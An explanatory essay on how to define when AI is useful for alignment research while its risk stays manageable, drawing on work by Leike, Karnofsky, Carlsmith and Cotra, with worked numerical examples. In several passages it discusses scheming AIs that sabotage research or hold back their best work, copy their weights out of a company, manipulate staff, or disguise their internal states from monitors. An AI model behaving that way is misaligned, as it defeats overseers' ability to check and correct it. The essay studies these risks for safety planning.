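# When AI is useful for alignment research and its risk is still manageable: how the two limits are defined

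## What the two edges are

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking whether they do. Checking matters because a system can behave well in training for more than one reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In training, an agent that had learned to go to that spot would have scored the same as one that had learned to collect the coin. The mistake was harmless in a game, but developers would want to discover a similar one in a more powerful system before putting it to work.

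AI helps more with some kinds of alignment work than others. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates empirical research (designing and running experiments once someone has settled what to aim for), conceptual research (working out what to aim for and how to measure it) and direct work on a particular system, such as auditing its training data. Cotton-Barratt expects AI to be best suited to empirical research, which needs mostly the same skills as ordinary AI research. Conceptual research is harder to automate because it offers no verifiable signal of progress.

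AI agents already do some of the empirical and direct work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known failures, including deception, in other models. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a target model for about 30 minutes and used benchmark scores to look for a better method. The best of these methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, so the result is little evidence about how well agents would do the conceptual work of deciding what to measure.

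### The plan to automate alignment research

Developers want much more of this automation because they expect AI to speed up the rest of AI research too. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) argues for it on the grounds that safety research has to keep pace as AI begins to build AI. Ajeya Cotra, who has led grantmaking in technical AI safety, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI systems a growing role in making later systems safe.

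Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe such a plan in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, in order to criticise it. Researchers start with a generation of AI agents, Agent 0, which they believe they can trust with research. Agent 0 and the human researchers work out how to align the next generation, Agent 1, and gather evidence about whether they have succeeded. If the evidence is good enough, Agent 1 joins them in studying Agent 2, and people delegate a larger share of the research at each step. The hope is that, so long as each increase in ability is small, every generation can do the research needed to align the next.

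The chain must start with an Agent 0 that is not scheming. Bowkis and colleagues call an agent scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. An agent that occasionally cheats on a coding test is misbehaving but not scheming. A scheming Agent 0 could sabotage the research on Agent 1, and the failure could carry over to later agents.

So the plan needs AI that helps a great deal while people can still manage its dangers. Strategists already have names for this period or one close to it, such as "crunch time" (when AI is rapidly speeding up AI research and little time remains to prepare) and the "sweet spot" (when AI is strong enough to help greatly with safety but not to escape human control). Cotra thinks the plan requires this window to last at least six months or a year and to be noticeable as people approach it. To notice it, people need a criterion for each edge,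 and the words "useful" and "dangerous" do not provide one. Carlsmith points out in *AI for AI safety* that AI systems already label the inner components of other models, watch their reasoning for signs of cheating and write code for experiments. AI has already passed the lower edge if any help counts as useful, but that edge may still be far off if only an AI that can run a whole research programme counts. A common target between these two readings is an "alignment MVP" (minimal viable product), an AI aligned and capable enough to speed up the alignment of more capable AI.

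### Which catastrophe

"Dangerous" is just as vague, because people may mean quite different events by an AI catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the upper edge can refer to a catastrophe from any of the three.

In misuse, a person intends the harm and the AI makes it easier, for example by helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The likelihood of misuse depends on who can access the model and how well its safeguards hold. According to the Report, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

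Loss of control means that one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. It can happen without an ill-intentioned user. The Report names three factors that would together allow it: the system has the necessary abilities, it has a propensity to use them against human control, and people have deployed it where it has or can gain the opportunity. Misalignment is the usual explanation for the propensity, so a misaligned system need not cause a catastrophe if it lacks the opportunity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also separates alignment from control, and says people might still control an unaligned system through sufficient safety measures, though researchers dispute whether any measures would suffice for a highly capable system.

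AI can disrupt society even when every system works as its developer intended. The Report's examples are large-scale job loss and a weakening of people's capacity to think and decide for themselves. Such harm would come from many systems spreading across an economy, so it is hard to attribute to a single model.

These risks can put the upper edge in different places for the same model. If only twenty researchers inside a company can use the model, outsiders have little chance to misuse it unless they steal it. But *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) lists AI research and development among the high-stakes settings for loss of control, along with the military and critical infrastructure. Risks that are each below a limit can also exceed it when combined. Suppose an assessor puts each of three kinds of catastrophe at 0.4% over a year. Each is below a 1% limit,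 but if they are roughly independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 1.2%, which is above it.

Developers also have to choose how bad an event must be to count. Stix and colleagues found no agreed definition of loss of control and proposed three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm and people contain it fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. A developer who counts only strict loss of control will place the upper edge further out than one who also counts the bounded kind.

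### A simple form of the band

Neither usefulness nor danger is easy to read off a model alone. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that what the most advanced systems can do depends on context, prompting, the tools people connect to them and their interactions with other systems. It helps, then, to apply both tests to a configuration, which has four parts:

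- the model, meaning the trained program itself;
- its elicitation, meaning how people draw out what it can do, by prompting, tools, more computing time or further training;
- its deployment context, meaning who uses it, with what permissions, tools, safeguards and scale;
- the people who check its work, with their skill and the time they have.

Some things appear under two headings. A tool such as a web browser can draw out more of an AI's ability and also give it a new way to affect the world, so changes meant to make an AI more useful often change its risk too.

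Write c for a configuration. Let S(c) be its speed-up: the time a research group needs for a given body of alignment research, to a given standard, without the configuration, divided by the time it needs with it. Let P(c) be the estimated chance that the configuration leads to a catastrophe over a stated period, such as a year. Two numbers that someone has to choose, k and r, turn these quantities into tests:

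- c is useful if S(c) ≥ k;
- c is manageable if P(c) ≤ r.

The band is the set of configurations with both S ≥ k and P ≤ r. If S and P both rise as models get stronger, with the other three parts of the configuration held fixed, the lower edge is the first model with S ≥ k and the upper edge is the last with P ≤ r. The band is empty when the lower edge is a stronger model than the upper edge.

S should include the time people spend checking the AI's work. In an invented example, people alone would finish a project in ten weeks. An AI does eight weeks' worth of the work in one week, people do the remaining two weeks' worth, and checking the AI's output takes them another three weeks. The project takes six weeks, so the speed-up is 10/6, or about 1.7, although the AI did its own share eight times as fast. Cutting the check to one week raises the speed-up to 2.5, but it may also raise P, because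 people are more likely to miss a flaw or an act of sabotage. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that checking everything slows the work down, but that people who stop checking may give the AI the power to take over.

The comparison also has to specify what "without it" means. A group that gives up the newest model may still have last year's, and the newest model's speed-up will be smaller when measured against last year's model than against no AI at all. Risk is similarly ambiguous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "marginal risk" for the risk a model adds to what is already present from other models and technologies, and this can be small even when the total risk is already too high.

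### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. Models A to D run with the same elicitation, in the same deployment context and with the same people checking.

| Model | Speed-up of alignment research, S | Estimated chance of catastrophe in a year, P |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | 0.02% |
| B | 2 | 0.2% |
| C | 4 | 0.8% |
| D | 10 | 5% |

Let k be 2 and r be 1%. Models B and C pass both tests, A helps too little, and D is too dangerous. If the developer decides that a doubling is not enough and raises k to 3, B no longer passes, and the lower edge moves from B to C. If k instead stays at 2 and a regulator lowers r to 0.5%, C no longer passes, and the upper edge moves from C to B. If both changes happen together, the lower edge is at C, the upper edge is at B, and the band is empty, even though the models and what is known about them have not changed.

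Changing the configuration can reopen the band. Suppose the developer cuts model C off from the internet and adds a second reviewer for every experiment, which lowers the speed-up from 4 to 3.2 and the estimated chance of catastrophe from 0.8% to 0.4%. Model C now passes even the stricter pair of tests.

A natural way to set k is by comparison with the speed of the research that makes AI more capable. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which AI speeds up the building of stronger AI, and one in which safe access to AI speeds up the work that keeps stronger AI safe. A threefold speed-up of alignment research may be plenty if capabilities research barely speeds up, but far too little if it becomes ten times as fast. On this reading, k rises with the speed of capabilities research, so the lower edge can move further away even as models improve.

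Other industries offer precedents for r. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Both rules state a period, which matters because a 1% chance each year comes to nearly 10% over a decade if the yearly chances are independent. Setting r also means weighing harms against benefits and deciding how far the cost of safeguards should count and how to handle uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate people to make these decisions.

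They also warn that estimates of risk from AI are still highly unreliable, which seriously weakens any definition based on P. Their remedy is to set the limit indirectly. A company first decides how much risk is too much, then works out the level of ability at which a model would exceed that risk, and uses that level as its working limit. Such a limit is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. It is easier to test than P, but it depends on every assumption about elicitation, deployment and checking used in the calculation, and it can be wrong when one of them changes.

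Bowkis and colleagues raise a deeper worry about relying on estimated risk. In their chain, the evidence that the next agent is safe comes increasingly from the current one, and that evidence may look convincing while containing errors that nobody has caught. A configuration's estimated risk can then pass the test P ≤ r when the true chance of catastrophe is far higher.

### Where the views part

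Most strategists could accept this form and still disagree about almost everything that goes into it. They disagree about the order of the edges. Carlsmith thinks that AI may become very useful for safety before it can disempower humanity, given good countermeasures, while others hold that AI will stay unhelpful or unsafe until people make radical progress on alignment themselves. They also disagree about who can check alignment research, and so about whether a fast stream of results speeds up the research at all. Some treat danger as a property of the model, in which case P hardly varies with the other three parts of the configuration, and others treat it as a property of the whole system around the model. A single scale from weak to strong may not be enough, either. Cotra considers the possibility of AI that is superb at improving AI and poor at everything else, including safety research.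 A developer with such a model would be moving quickly toward the upper edge without having reached the lower one.

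## The view that AI becomes useful at the level of a human researcher

On one view, the lower limit is the point at which AI can do the work of a human expert in alignment research. A weaker AI saves researchers some time, but the amount of research still depends on how many capable people a developer can hire. Once AI can do an expert's work, the developer can get more research by buying more computing power.

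Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, proposed the alignment MVP in 2022 for roughly these reasons. He thought alignment research had more promising projects than people to pursue them, and that people might never solve the whole problem by themselves. Building a system to help them seemed more realistic to him. The system would have to be much better than the models of the time, but it would not need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it would work faster and try many things in parallel.

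An AI could also offer far more ideas than a person can. Leike asked what the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future model would look like, or the best of a million. Suppose one idea in a thousand is excellent. If the ideas are independent, 100 of them have about a 10% chance of including an excellent one, and 10,000 almost certainly include one. So the model's ideas can be mediocre on average and still be useful, provided that someone can recognise a good one. Leike holds that evaluating ideas is often easier than generating them. If the model keeps producing variants of the same idea, the chances of getting an excellent one are lower than these figures.

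Leike also required less alignment. The system could fail to reveal much of what it knows, as long as it sometimes helped researchers. It also wouldn't need to act in the physical world or use the open internet. A developer could therefore keep much of the speed-up, S, while restricting the system's deployment context, which should lower the estimated chance of catastrophe, P.

### OpenAI's superalignment team

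In 2023 OpenAI made this plan the goal of a new "superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. Rob Wiblin read from the announcement in his 80,000 Hours interview with Leike. The team had four years, and 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It planned to build a "roughly human-level" automated alignment researcher and have it do most of the remaining work.

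Leike explained "human-level" in two ways. He told Wiblin that the target was a system about as smart as the smartest alignment researchers. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he told the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, that AI would gradually take over tasks from everyone on the team, one type at a time, while the people concentrated on whatever was left. He did not expect the system to have a human's mix of skills, since language models already surpassed any person in factual recall but were still bad at arithmetic.

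Leike wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, which he said would multiply research output by 10, 100 or even 1,000. If AI takes over a share *a* of the researchers' working time and does that work in almost no time, the speed-up is 1/(1 − *a*). That is 10 for a share of 90%, 100 for 99% and 1,000 for 99.9%. The formula uses the share of time, not of tasks, so if AI does 99 tasks out of 100 but the last one originally took a fifth of the researchers' time, the speed-up cannot exceed 5.

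Filan doubted that the last part would be small, since he thought deciding what to work on was a large part of the difficulty. Leike replied that even this could be done in small pieces. A researcher could show the AI a finished paper, state the wider goals in the prompt, ask for the next experiment, and judge the suggestion straight away. The AI would not have to pursue a goal of its own over several years. Leike conceded that a system trained step by step might be less capable than one trained on final results, but he thought this acceptable because an alignment researcher does not have to compete in a market.

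He did not claim that a human-level system would be safe. He wanted to measure separately how well a model could help with alignment research and how well it could lie consistently or copy its own weights out of the company (weights are the numbers that make up the trained model). He said that the order in which models gain these skills was an empirical question.

The team didn't get far enough to answer the question. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, about three years before the deadline, after Sutskever and Leike had left. Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic, according to Longterm Wiki.

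### Karnofsky's "human-level-ish" AI

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), Holden Karnofsky works through the choices of an imaginary company, Magma, that is close to building AI able to transform the world. Magma succeeds if its AI is advanced enough to help significantly with the company's goals but very unlikely to cause a global catastrophe through misalignment. This nearly defines the range between the two limits, but it gives no number for either. Karnofsky declined to put a figure on "very unlikely" because people disagree so much about how likely catastrophe is by default and what odds are good enough.

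In a later post, *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky calls the first very powerful systems "human-level-ish". He finds it plausible that aligning them will be easy, and also plausible that it will be extremely hard. He is hopeful partly because simple safety measures may work at about this level, even if they fail above it. For example, developers might train an AI on readings of its own internal states, which an AI of roughly human ability may be unable to disguise. A much stronger AI might be able to disguise them, notice signs that it is being tested, or argue with other AIs in ways that people cannot follow well enough to judge. If Karnofsky is right, developers have a reason to do as much alignment research as they can with human-level-ish AI before they build anything stronger.

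His account of usefulness depends more on having many AIs than on having brilliant ones. He thinks interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is promising because many fairly narrow AI researchers could carry out large numbers of analyses. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (2022), he suggests that even "limited" AI might do a great deal of alignment research. Such an AI might only write the code that a particular person would have written, or it might know a lot about alignment but too little about human psychology to manipulate anyone.

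Karnofsky also argues that alignment research does not have to keep up with capabilities research for long. It could be enough to find an alignment method that keeps working as AI gets stronger, or to produce a demonstration of danger that persuades governments to act. The speed-up that counts as useful, k, would then depend less on the pace of capabilities research, and a modest speed-up could be sufficient if it produced one of these results early. But the same AIs could do huge amounts of work on making AI more capable, and Karnofsky accepts that only months might separate human-level-ish AI from something far stronger.

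### Carlsmith's two paths

An April 2025 essay by Carlsmith makes the most explicit argument for aiming at expert level. He sets a higher bar than Leike did in 2022, defining an alignment MVP as an AI that can safely do every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the best human researchers. He compares two ways of reaching an aligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person. On the "humans-only path", people do all the research themselves, while on the "alignment MVP path" they first build an MVP and then continue with its help.

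Suppose the humans-only path is viable, meaning that people could work out how to build an aligned superintelligence without AI labour. They could then also build an MVP, which is no harder. With the MVP, they could still do everything they would have done alone, and they would have expert help as well. So the MVP path is viable whenever the humans-only path is. The converse does not hold, because people might be able to build an MVP but be unable to build an aligned superintelligence without one.

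Carlsmith also thinks that an MVP would be much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence, though he grants that others may dispute this. If he is right, the MVP path is faster and more likely to succeed with the same resources, even where both paths would work. He points out that people already assume such a path in capabilities research, where they expect AI to automate the work gradually rather than human researchers to build superintelligence unaided.

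The logical part of the argument is sound, but it shows only that people who could succeed alone could also succeed with an MVP. It leaves open whether anyone could do either. It also assumes that the MVP is safe, since safety is part of the definition. A developer who mistakes a scheming AI for an MVP may be worse off than one with no AI. The path is attractive in practice because an MVP is claimed to be much easier to build, but that claim is a judgement about a system that nobody has built.

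Carlsmith accepts that both paths might fail. People might not be clever enough to build an MVP, or expert-level research might not be enough to align a superintelligence, however much of it is done. In that case, he says, people could choose not to build superintelligence or try to enhance human researchers, for example by running emulations of human brains on computers.

He gives a separate reason to think that expert-level ability will arrive in time. An AI able to cause loss of control would probably also be able to do top-level alignment research, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. So for some period before any loss of control, someone would probably have an AI able to serve as an MVP. This supports the claim that the edges come in the right order, but it does not show that the gap between them is long enough to use or that the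 developer can get the research out of the AI. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples to train on, the developer may not put in the effort to adapt the AI to the work, and a scheming AI could hold back its best research.

### An alignment MVP is not yet hand-off

Hand-off is the stage at which people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring the safety or quality of automated alignment research. Carlsmith distinguishes it from the MVP because an AI can do expert-level research while its safety still depends partly on human supervision. In principle, this could remain true even of AI researchers well above human level.

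People can keep a role in automated research without slowing it down. Carlsmith describes a fully automated research process that continues while people evaluate the work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. The AIs would be doing all the research, but hand-off would not have happened, because people could still change the result. If people stopped reading the work, or could no longer tell a good result from a bad one, the process would become hand-off even though nobody had decided on it.

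A developer can therefore reach either stage without the other. It could build an MVP and keep supervising it for years, or, if its staff have run out of time, it could hand research over to an AI well below expert level. The MVP is defined by what the AI can safely do and hand-off by what people still contribute, so evidence that an AI has reached expert level does not by itself justify leaving it unsupervised.

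Leike's target has moved closer to handing alignment research over to AI. In 2022 he considered an occasionally helpful system enough. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, wants a model that is as good as his team at alignment research and that they "trust more than ourselves" to do it well. He told Filan in 2023 that people should always stay in the loop somehow, but a team that trusts the model more than itself has less reason to overrule it.

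### How near Leike thinks the target is

Leike wrote in January 2026 that alignment "increasingly looks solvable" and that the automated alignment researcher was in sight. By then Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing almost all of his team's research code and doing most of the work of reading transcripts, which record what other models did. It could mostly run standard experiments by itself. Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's models had also passed the brainstorming interview that the alignment team gives researchers.

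Leike's optimism came partly from tests in which one AI agent tries to draw a model into misbehaving and another model judges the result. Anthropic's models improved markedly on this measure between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. He calls the measure very imperfect but the best available. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that more capable models have also become more aligned on several measures, but says the improvement is too small for the higher stakes that come with greater ability.

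Leike concedes that current alignment work is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what the models produce. He expects people to understand the work of a human-level AI researcher too, since it would fall within his team's expertise. This is a strong reason to aim for human level and no higher, but it applies only to individual pieces of work. Leike told Filan that nobody could look at everything produced by the equivalent of millions of researchers.

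Leike also reports little progress on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria for success, although his team spent much of 2025 on them. One example is research taste, the sense of which questions are worth pursuing. He suggests ways around this, such as letting models try many things, keeping the most interesting findings and having models replicate them repeatedly. He also says his team spends only a very small part of its time on decisions of taste. But that may understate their importance, because a decision that takes an afternoon can determine whether the next three months of work are worth anything.

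### Which expert, which tasks, how reliably and at what cost

The proposals use different experts to define "human expert level." Leike has used both the smartest people in the field and his own team, Carlsmith uses top human experts, and Karnofsky avoids the choice by adding "-ish." The agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues did better than experienced researchers, so on one reading AI has already reached expert level. But reducing a known failure in a few hours requires much less than choosing a research direction and following it for a year. Experts also disagree about which alignment research is good, so one panel could judge an AI to be at expert level while another judged it to be well below.

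The choice of tasks matters even more. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Karnofsky and Soares, who is far more pessimistic about alignment, agree that AI would have to produce novel insights and challenge existing paradigms to help a lot. A coding assistant would not be enough. Carlsmith's definition requires expert ability at all the cognitive tasks, so an AI that falls short at even one does not qualify. Expert ability at every task may be enough for a large speed-up, but it is not necessary. An AI that is excellent at everything except research taste would not be an MVP in Carlsmith's sense, but if its team spent 5% of its time on decisions of taste, then by the formula above it could speed up the team's work as much as twentyfold.

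Reliability matters because research has many steps. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps without an error only about 36% of the time, if errors are independent and nobody corrects them. At 99% per step, the figure is about 82%. Leike's occasionally helpful system would be enough for finding new ideas, since researchers can discard many bad ones, but checking whether the next model is safe to run requires more reliability because there may be no second attempt.

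The amount of computing power an expert-level AI needs also matters, because the case for such an AI is that it can turn computing power into research. If a year of its work takes more computing power than the developer can spare, the AI has reached the standard without adding much research. Experiments also need computing power.

### Research output at three possible edges

In a hypothetical group, ten people each work 50 weeks a year. Without AI, a project takes 50 weeks of one person's time: 35 on coding, running experiments and reading the results; 10 on choosing the question and interpreting the findings; and 5 on checking. The group finishes ten projects a year.

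A useful assistant cuts the 35 weeks to 10, and people do the rest as before. A substitute for a top researcher does everything except set the overall direction and do the final check, which together take people five weeks per project. After hand-off, people spend no time on projects, and the group has enough computing power for 400 projects a year.

| Possible lower edge | People's time per project | Projects a year | Speed-up, S | Projects that people check |
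|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 weeks | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Useful assistant | 25 weeks | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Substitute for a top researcher | 5 weeks | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Hand-off | none | 400 | 40 | none |

The row that marks the lower edge depends on k. If k is 2, so that doubling the pace of alignment research is enough, the assistant already qualifies. If k is 5, the group needs the substitute, and if k is 20, it needs hand-off. The view that AI becomes useful at expert level therefore depends on the assumption that a doubling is too little and a tenfold speed-up is enough. That assumption is reasonable if capabilities research is speeding up several times over, but too demanding otherwise.

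Hand-off is faster than the substitute only when people's time, rather than computing power, limits the research. If the group has computing power for only 40 projects a year, both give a speed-up of 4, so with hand-off the group would give up its checks and gain no speed.

The 40 in the last row is also less certain than the other figures, because S counts only work that meets a given standard, and after hand-off no person checks whether the work meets it. If a third of the 400 projects contained serious errors, the group would have to rely on AI to find them.

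*Alignment is not solved* mentions an informal poll from late 2025, around the release of Claude Opus 4.5, in which alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If output is proportional to staff, that implies a speed-up of about 1.1 to 1.3 times, well short of the assistant in the table, even though Claude was already writing almost all the research code. The poll is rough, and managers may have had other reasons to protect their staff. Newer models may well have increased the speed-up.

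## Crunch time and the sweet spot as definitions of the band

An AI could reach expert level years before anyone loses control of it, or only weeks before, so a planner can't tell from its skill how much time is left to use it. Some strategists therefore define the band by how AI changes the pace of events. Ajeya Cotra explained her version in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026.

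### What starts crunch time

For Cotra, crunch time starts when AI has fully or almost fully automated research at the leading AI company, and the company is moving much faster as a result. Progress that she would otherwise expect to take 10, 20 or 30 years might then take a year or two, or even six months. The AIs at the start of this period may not be very dangerous, but she worries that the company would move quickly from them to AIs that nobody can control.

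"Almost fully automated" is still vague. In a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed more precise markers, based on what would happen to a field if its people or its machines disappeared. Farms, for example, depend heavily on machines but would produce nothing without people. AI research reaches "adequacy" when AIs could make some progress by themselves. It reaches "parity" when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed progress up. Cotra had earlier defined full automation as the point where the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%, which she places somewhat beyond parity.

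Suppose a company's progress would fall by 60% without its researchers and by 80% without its AIs. The company has reached parity but is far from full automation under the 25% test.

Cotra guesses that AI research could go from adequacy to parity in a couple of years, and from parity to supremacy within another year. By that guess, the window before supremacy would last about three years if it starts at adequacy, but a year at most if it starts at parity. Adequacy would give the earlier warning, but Cotra concedes that it would be hard to spot, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it. She thought AI had not yet reached adequacy, but wouldn't have been very surprised to learn that it had.

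These markers all measure how far AI has taken over the research that makes AI more capable. None measures S, the speed-up of alignment research, so crunch time could start while S is still low.

### Why AI labour matters most in crunch time

Rob Wiblin asked Cotra why crunch time should matter, since people could use AI for safety as soon as it is able to help. She partly agreed, but gave two reasons for concentrating on this period. People may have only about 12 months left, so they have to favour work that produces results quickly. They will also have AIs that are very good at AI research, which they can use to improve AI at other things. If the best model is poor at biodefence, for example, a large effort to train it and build tools for it may be worthwhile, because AIs can do much of that work.

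Cotra wants to use this labour for more than alignment research. AIs could also find and patch security flaws before attackers exploit them, speed up the response to new pathogens, or help governments reach agreements. But a company that uses its AIs for this work has fewer left to build better AI, and it might lose its lead if its competitors don't do the same. Cotra therefore hopes that a clear alarm would prompt companies to coordinate.

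### Cotra's conditions for the plan

Cotra's window has to be noticeable in advance, open before AI is uncontrollably powerful or has created unacceptable risk, and last at least six months or a year without a drastic slowdown. Cotra says that if AI instead passes some threshold of generality and becomes superintelligent within days or weeks, people would probably not notice before it was too late.

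How long the band would last without a slowdown matters even to someone who intends to slow down. Making AI progress ten times slower would stretch a year-long band to a decade, but a week-long band to only ten weeks. People also need time to agree on the slowdown.

Cotra's 12 months may overstate the usable time, because that period ends with a superintelligence that could easily take over the world. The risk P would probably pass any reasonable limit r before then. If P passed r after seven months, the usable time would barely meet her minimum.

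It is also unclear whether people would notice in time. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that existing data, mostly scores on capability benchmarks, may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. A company could therefore see its research accelerating without knowing whether its alignment work was keeping pace. Good forecasters can also underestimate AI progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026), Cotra wrote that her January forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative, ten months before they were due. Some warnings are hard to miss, such as AI agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, called it a major warning shot that might also be the last in Planned Obsolescence's *the hugging face attack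 surprised me*.

Even a long, visible window is of little use if the AIs don't want to help. Wiblin suggested that people who distrust an AI's alignment research could still use it on other problems. Cotra disagreed, because a misaligned AI that might later want to threaten people with a bioweapon would also have a reason to do bad biodefence work. She is fairly optimistic that control techniques, which restrict and monitor an AI's actions, will get useful work from early systems that are not yet far beyond human ability. But control would not help if the AIs were good only at AI research.

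### What the sweet spot asks of a planner

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she wants people to spend longer in the sweet spot, where AI is very helpful but people are still in control. A planner with this aim has to get as much protective work as possible out of the available AIs and delay the arrival of AIs too powerful to control.

A pause is one way to delay them, and Cotra thinks it can be partial. By default, she expects almost 100% of AI labour to go into making AI better and more plentiful. A complete pause would reduce that share to 0%, and companies could choose any share in between. Redirecting the labour also gives people a way to use the pause, since AIs that stop building better AI can work on protection.

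This reasoning led Cotra to accept a little more capabilities research than a strict pause would allow. She thinks a further step might be worth taking if it made AI much better at biodefence while people could still control it. She would like the transition from automated AI research to vastly superhuman AI to take 10 or 20 years instead of one, with many small pauses and changes of direction. She prefers this to stopping for ten years and then restarting, which could bring a sudden jump. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has since proposed a similar timescale in *AI 2040: Plan A*. In their summary of his interview with 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe the plan as roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development.

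Carlsmith calls the general strategy of using AI labour to improve people's ability to handle the alignment problem "AI for AI safety". In his "AI for AI safety sweet spot", the AIs cannot do catastrophic harm and people are getting a lot of useful, high-quality work from them. He thinks people could create a sweet spot even with scheming AIs. They would need to check the research well enough to catch sabotage, stop the AIs from holding back their best work, and close off other routes to harm, such as an AI copying itself out of the company or manipulating its staff. Carlsmith considers using scheming AIs in this way very dangerous and would want it to be temporary.

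Cotra describes the sweet spot mainly by how powerful the AIs are, while Carlsmith says it depends on the whole configuration, including the checks on the AIs. By his account, the same model could be in the sweet spot at one company and outside it at another with weaker checks. People can therefore stay in the sweet spot longer by improving the checks as well as by slowing development.

Carlsmith thinks that with automated alignment research, people wouldn't have to hold AI back for as long as slow human researchers would need. But he thinks they would still need to slow down, because rushing through the research during an explosion in AI capabilities would be extremely dangerous.

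### A 12-month window with different shares for safety

Suppose a company's AIs can do the work of 100,000 researchers, and the company will have an uncontrollable AI in 12 months if they all work on capabilities. If the AIs' productivity stays constant and capabilities progress is proportional to the labour spent on it, giving a share *s* of the labour to safety extends this window to 12/(1 − *s*) months.

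| Share of AI labour given to safety | Length of the window | Safety work done, in researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12 months | 100 |
| 10% | 13 months | 11,000 |
| 50% | 24 months | 100,000 |
| 90% | 120 months | 900,000 |

The 0.1% share is Cotra's own example of how the plan could fail, with perhaps 100 of a company's 100,000 AI workers on safety. That might still be more safety labour than the company had before, but very little given how fast things were moving. Giving half the labour to safety provides a thousand times as much safety work and doubles the time to use it. Under these assumptions, the tenfold slowdown that Cotra wants requires giving safety a 90% share.

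The assumption that progress is proportional to labour favours the plan. Many of the AIs may be duplicating one another's work or waiting for the same chips, so taking some away might not slow capabilities research much. If progress depends on the square root of labour, a 50% share lengthens the window to only 17 months and a 90% share to 38, and a tenfold slowdown would require a 99% share.

Competition could shorten the window further. Suppose a rival is two months behind and keeps all its AIs on capabilities. It will reach an uncontrollable AI in month 14, whatever the first company does. The first company then gains two months instead of twelve by giving half its labour to safety, and gets about 58,000 researcher-years of safety work instead of 100,000.

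Delay also reduces the labour that goes to safety. If the company has no rival but spends the first four months debating whether to redirect half its labour, the window lasts 20 months and safety gets about 67,000 researcher-years. Cotra thinks any large corporation will struggle to change direction suddenly. She would rather companies steadily raise the share of labour they give to safety as their AIs improve.

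More labour can't always make up for a shorter window. Cotra points out that a deep theoretical problem may need several insights, each of which depends on the one before. A hundred AIs can search for the next insight in parallel, but they can't start on the one after it until they find it. If a problem needs five insights and each takes at least three months, it will take at least 15 months regardless of the amount of labour, so it can't be solved in a year but might be solved in 24 months.

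Cotra thinks the most likely reason for the plan to fail is that companies do not redirect enough labour, though she also thinks alignment might prove too hard. Wiblin (2026), in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan...*, notes that none of the companies has committed to redirecting a particular share. Without a commitment, outsiders can't tell whether a company plans for the first row of the table or the third.

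### The case for starting now

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for scheming, thinks it is a mistake to wait for anything like crunch time, and argues in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025) that using AI for safety should already be a priority. He expects different kinds of safety work to become automatable at different times. For instance, AI could take on much of the technical work of testing and monitoring models before it could help much with working out which threats to test for. By this reasoning, each kind of work has its own lower edge, and AI has already passed some of them.

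Hobbhahn distinguishes "pipeline automation", in which AI carries out a procedure people designed, from "research automation", in which AI also helps come up with the ideas. He thought the AI of 2025 could already automate many safety pipelines, but he was much more sceptical that it could automate research.

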